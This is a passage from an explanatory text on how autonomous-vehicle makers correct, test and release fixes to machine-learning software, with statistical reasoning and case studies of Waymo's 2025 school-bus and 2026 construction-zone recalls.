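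Manufacturers often need several responses because some take effect faster than others. A robotaxi company can close a road to its fleet within hours, while retraining and testing may take weeks. Changing how engineers write requirements takes longer still, but it can also protect against failures that have not happened yet.

A patch for one scene does not correct the procedure that left that scene out of the training data. Suppose a car hits a ladder that has fallen off a van, and engineers add 5,000 pictures of ladders to the training data. The detector learns to recognise ladders, but three months later another car hits a mattress, because nobody changed the procedure for deciding which kinds of debris to include. The engineers could have found this weakness after the first crash by testing the detector on 50 other kinds of debris missing from the data. If it had missed 20 of them, they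 would have known that the problem was not limited to ladders.

### From interim protection to monitoring

In section 7, a detector missed a cyclist because she was wearing a dark coat and the sun was low behind her. This case can illustrate how a company makes a change.

1. Interim protection. The company stops its cars from driving towards a low sun. The cars can calculate the sun's position from the time, the date and the map, so this restriction does not depend on the faulty detector.
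2. Impact analysis. Engineers list everything that relies on the detector, such as the tracker, the planner and the runtime monitor, and every claim in the safety argument that relies on its results.
3. Retraining. They correct the requirement so that it covers low sun, collect suitable images and retrain the detector. They keep some of the new images for testing.
4. Regression tests. They run the new version on scenes that the old version handled well, to find out whether it still does.
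5. Revised safety argument. They replace the evidence that came from the old detector and record why the earlier tests missed the weakness.
6. Approval. People who did not make the change decide whether to release it. Where vehicles need type approval, the manufacturer also has to establish whether the update affects an approved system and, if so, involve the authority.
7. Staged release. A small part of the fleet receives the update first, and the company keeps the old version ready in case it has to go back.
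8. Monitoring. The company watches the indicators linked to the changed claims, and lifts the interim restriction only when it has enough evidence that the update works.

A staged release limits the damage if the tests missed something. Suppose a fleet of 1,000 cars each drives 200 kilometres a day, and an update causes one false emergency stop every 20,000 kilometres. If every car receives the update at once, there will be about ten false stops on the first day. If only 50 cars receive it, there will be about three in six days, with a 95% chance of at least one. The company can then withdraw the update before it reaches the other 950 cars.

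During a staged release, two versions of the software are on the road. Engineers have to record which version each car was running, or they may blame the new version for an incident that the old one caused.

### Why retraining can damage sound behaviour

When programmers correct a line of conventional code, they can often work out which functions use it. In a neural network, the same weights contribute to the response to cyclists, lamp posts and shadows, so adjusting them for one kind of image can alter the response to all the others. If engineers try to improve the detection of cyclists in dark coats by adding thousands of dark shapes labelled as cyclists to the training data, the detector may start to classify shadows as cyclists, and the car will brake unnecessarily.

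Engineers reduce this risk by mixing the old examples with the new ones or by allowing only some of the weights to change. They still have to test the result, and an average score can hide new failures. Suppose the old version fails in 100 of 10,000 recorded scenes and the new version fails in 70. The new version may have corrected 90 of the old failures and introduced 60 new ones. If the 90 were late reactions to parked cars and the 60 are missed pedestrians, the new version is more dangerous even though it fails less often. Engineers therefore need to compare the two versions scene by scene.

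Improving one component can disrupt the rest of the system. Suppose a retrained detector finds more pedestrians, but its typical confidence scores fall from 0.95 to 0.85. A monitor that raises an alarm below 0.9 would then go off constantly. Regression tests therefore have to cover the whole vehicle as well as the component that changed.

### What the old evidence is still worth

After an update, some evidence remains valid because it does not concern the software. Retraining the detector does not change the car's braking distance or the fleet's measurement of how often cyclists ride on roads that face a low sun. Evidence about drivers depends partly on the software. If an update makes take-over requests much rarer, drivers may take longer to respond because they no longer expect them.

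The engineers measured the detector's error rate on weights that have since been replaced, so they have to measure it again, including in scenes unrelated to the change.

The driving record of the whole vehicle is the hardest to judge. Engineers can run the old and new versions on stored sensor data and compare how they act. If the new version would have acted identically in 98% of situations, the old record is still good evidence about those, and engineers can concentrate on the remaining 2%. But they should discount the old record by more than 2%, because most of the danger may lie in the situations where the versions differ.

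Some of the statistical methods in section 8 reuse most of the record from before the change by assuming that the change was an improvement, but that assumption needs its own evidence.

### Continuous updates and the safety case

Many companies now use continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD), in which automatic tools build, test and release small software changes frequently. This makes working through eight steps for every release a heavy burden. For their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld (2026) interviewed 12 people from industry and research about applying ISO/PAS 8800 in this setting. They also drew diagrams to help companies apply it, and later interviewed six other people about the diagrams.

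Some interviewees knew ISO/PAS 8800, but their organisations did not formally apply it. It is new and voluntary, and companies that adopt it now may have to redo the work when the requirements change. One participant thought it made no sense to compile a safety case for each of "thousands of updates", and said auditors generally accept evidence that a company is doing some of the work. Another described teams that write the software before bringing in the safety engineers, so the hazard analysis covers decisions that nobody wants to reopen.

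Participants also described the difficulty of testing changes across vehicle variants. A car contains many connected computers, and a new software version for one has to work with the software on all the others, including in cars that are several years old. One participant said that companies cannot test all these combinations and have to take risks. A regression test on one vehicle model may therefore provide little evidence about another.

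Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld recommend building fewer variants and having teams check their work against the specification at fixed points in each development cycle. Participants in the second round were open to using AI tools for this work, but all rejected full automation. They thought automation was most suitable for managing data and least suitable for turning safety goals into requirements. That caution seems sensible, because a wrong requirement can make every later test misleading, as the 95% target for stop signs did in section 7.

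The thesis had only 18 participants, so it can identify problems but not show how common they are. Eleven of the participants worked in Sweden. Most were generally familiar with the subject but had no practical experience of it, and several of their complaints were about the older ISO 26262. The researchers relied on what participants told them and did not observe any development work. Even so, the finding that organisations were not formally applying ISO/PAS 8800 is plausible, because ISO had published the document only about 18 months earlier.

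Companies can reduce the burden by dividing the safety argument into parts and recording which components each part depends on. They would then need to recheck only a few claims after changing a map display, but still many after retraining a detector.

### How many clean encounters are enough

Suppose a car's software handled 1% of its encounters with a certain hazard wrongly. The company releases a fix, and the next 200 encounters all go well. If the fix had no effect at all, the chance of this would be

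0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

or about 13%. A useless fix would therefore pass this check about one time in eight. A fix that only halved the error rate would pass it 37% of the time.

With 300 clean encounters, the chance that a useless fix passes falls to 5%, in line with the rule of three. Passing this test would show only that the fix had some effect. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate had fallen from 1% to below 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 clean encounters.

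Knowing the triggering condition makes the check much more powerful. Suppose a fifth of the encounters happened in low sun, and all the errors were among them. The error rate in low sun was then 5%, and only about 40 of 200 ordinary encounters would test the fix. If the company instead collects 200 encounters in low sun, a useless fix has only about a 1 in 28,500 chance of passing. But if the engineers are wrong about the cause, they will have tested the wrong encounters, so they also need an ordinary sample.

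The timing of a fix can make it look more effective than it is, because companies tend to act after an unusually bad period. If a fleet averages four incidents a month and the company responds to a month with nine, the next month will probably have fewer whatever the company does. A fairer comparison uses a long period before the fix, or runs cars with the old and the new software on the same streets in the same weeks. The company could not justify running both versions if it knew that the old one was dangerous.

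### The Waymo school bus recall

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side. Every state requires drivers to stop while children get on or off. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near students getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side.

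| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Most of Waymo's fleet receives a software release from August |
| 22 September | The Atlanta car drives around the bus |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release an urgent correction |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the correction in stages |
| 20 November | Austin's school district asks Waymo to stop driving when school buses are in use |
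| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a bus in Austin after a wrong answer from a remote assistant |
| 23 January | The NTSB opens an investigation |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall worked |

Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had programmed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and moved the car on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

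The rule about priority vehicles was older than the August release and, according to Waymo, had not caused this behaviour before. A change to prediction had therefore made the planning rule dangerous. Engineers who tested only the accuracy of the new predictions might have missed the problem.

Waymo found an event from 22 September through its own monitoring, and in October it analysed why its cars were passing more buses. The correction stopped the software from prioritising clearing the way over waiting for the bus. This was sensible because it should work even when the prediction is wrong. However, the correction did not reach every car until eight weeks after the first known event.

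The explanation does not clearly cover all the violations. Waymo linked 12 citations to the problem, all from between 25 September and 14 November. The head of NHTSA's defect investigations noted in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) that Austin's school district alone had documented 19 incidents, so at least seven of those were not among the 12 citations. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025. The August release cannot have caused any that happened in May.

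### Violations after the correction

The school district reported five violations after Waymo told it on 5 November that the updates were in place. Waymo was still installing them until 17 November, so the cars involved may have been running the old software. This explanation does not apply to the later cases. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports a 20th citation by 1 December, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four more violations between 11 December and 12 January.

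These cases prove that cars with the correction could still pass a stopped bus, but the correction may have made this less common. In its November letter, the district put the average at 1.5 violations a week, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*. If there were about four school weeks between early December and 12 January, we would expect about six violations at the old rate. The chance of four or fewer at that rate would have been 29%, so the lower count could easily be luck.

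In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes and a car park for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three violations followed the test (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). He also said that some cars had passed a bus without stopping at all, which a rule about when to set off again may not prevent.

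The best-documented case had yet another immediate cause, a remote assistant's wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

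On these preliminary findings, the November correction could not have prevented the violation, because the car had waited and then followed a human assistant's answer. Waymo would need to find out why the assistant was wrong. The image may have been unclear, or the assistant may have been in a hurry. Waymo could also change the design so that one person's answer cannot override evidence that a stop arm is extended. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

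### Why Waymo kept driving at school times

The district wanted Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its update had made the cars better than human drivers in these situations.

Waymo's position has some merit. The requested hours add up to more than eight a day and include both rush hours, and some passengers would have travelled with human drivers instead. Austin had issued more than 7,000 citations for passing school buses, only 24 of them to Waymo, but those totals mean little without knowing how often Waymo's vehicles and other drivers encountered a bus.

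Austin's police countered that about 98% of people who received one citation did not receive another, FOX 7 Austin reported. This comparison is also unfair, since a company's whole fleet encounters far more buses than one driver does. But it does illustrate that a Waymo car's violation, unlike a human driver's, may reveal a weakness in every car with the same software.

Waymo could have tried a narrower restriction, such as keeping its cars away from known bus stops at pick-up times. This would have been less disruptive than an eight-hour halt and would have protected children while engineers checked the correction. The case for this restriction was strong because the danger was specific. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* reported that children were visible in seven of the 22 videos recorded by then.

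### The query of November 2026

In November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles, to assess the remedy and find out why violations had continued. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that "a majority of incidents" happened after the remedy date. NHTSA had already taken a similar step over Tesla's Autopilot remedy.

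This does not show that the rate failed to fall. The August release was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished installing the correction, and roughly 35 school weeks followed before the query. If violations had fallen from three a week to one, there would have been 27 before and 35 after. NHTSA could determine whether the rate fell if it knew how many buses Waymo's cars encountered in each period. It asked for this number in December 2025, along with the software version in each incident and the role of remote assistants, in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

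These figures are not public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, notes that NHTSA withheld the total number of incidents as confidential. It also quotes Waymo as saying it has "received no citations since March".

If that is correct, it is encouraging. At the old rate, Austin alone would have issued about 30 citations in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November, and chance cannot explain a fall from 30 to zero. But a citation requires a camera on the bus and a police officer who reviews the video, so violations can go uncited. The number would also fall if Waymo had started to avoid school buses. Waymo's and NHTSA's statements can both be true, because the later incidents may have happened before April or not led to a citation.

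| Question | What is known by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Did Waymo cars pass stopped school buses after the correction? | Yes, according to bus cameras, the NTSB and NHTSA |
| Did the August release cause the earlier violations? | Waymo says so for 12 citations |
| Did a car hit anyone while passing a bus? | Waymo reported no collisions up to the recall, and the NTSB found none on 12 January |
| Why did violations continue? | NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating |
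| Was the remedy inadequate? | NHTSA is investigating and has made no finding |
| Have the violations stopped since March 2026? | Waymo reports no citations, and nobody has published independent figures |

### The construction-zone recall of June 2026

Waymo responded differently when its cars drove into closed sections of freeway. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and entered construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced what NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) calls "operational mitigations". These improved how the cars recognised and responded to freeway closures.

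On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered lanes under construction by driving between the cones. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. In Phoenix, the cars had failed to recognise signs for planned closures. The April measures may have worked for closures like those in Phoenix, but they had not removed the wider weakness.

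Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and in May it decided to keep the restriction until it had identified and dealt with the root causes. This was a stricter condition than in April, when it had waited until the mitigations were in place. It filed the recall for 3,871 vehicles in June, began updating them on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reported that service on ordinary streets continued throughout.

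The freeway restriction protected people while the engineers worked, whereas the school bus correction did not protect people from a car until that car received it. The restriction was also easier to impose, because a robotaxi can usually take another route to avoid a freeway, while school buses stop all over a city. This explains part of the difference between the two responses, but not why Waymo rejected any pause at school times.

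Waymo's remedy includes new software that is better at recognising construction zones and gives them more weight against other hazards. The software also slows the car when it detects that the car may already be in a zone, which reduces the danger if recognition fails. Waymo improved its information about planned construction and gave remote assistants more ways to help.

This combination makes the cars safer but complicates the check. If no car enters a construction zone for six months, that may be because Waymo knew where the zones were and routed its cars around them. The record would then show little about whether the software can recognise cones without that information. Engineers could test this on a closed track or in simulation by withholding information about planned construction. On the road, they should separately count zones missing from Waymo's information, because only those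 test the software on its own.
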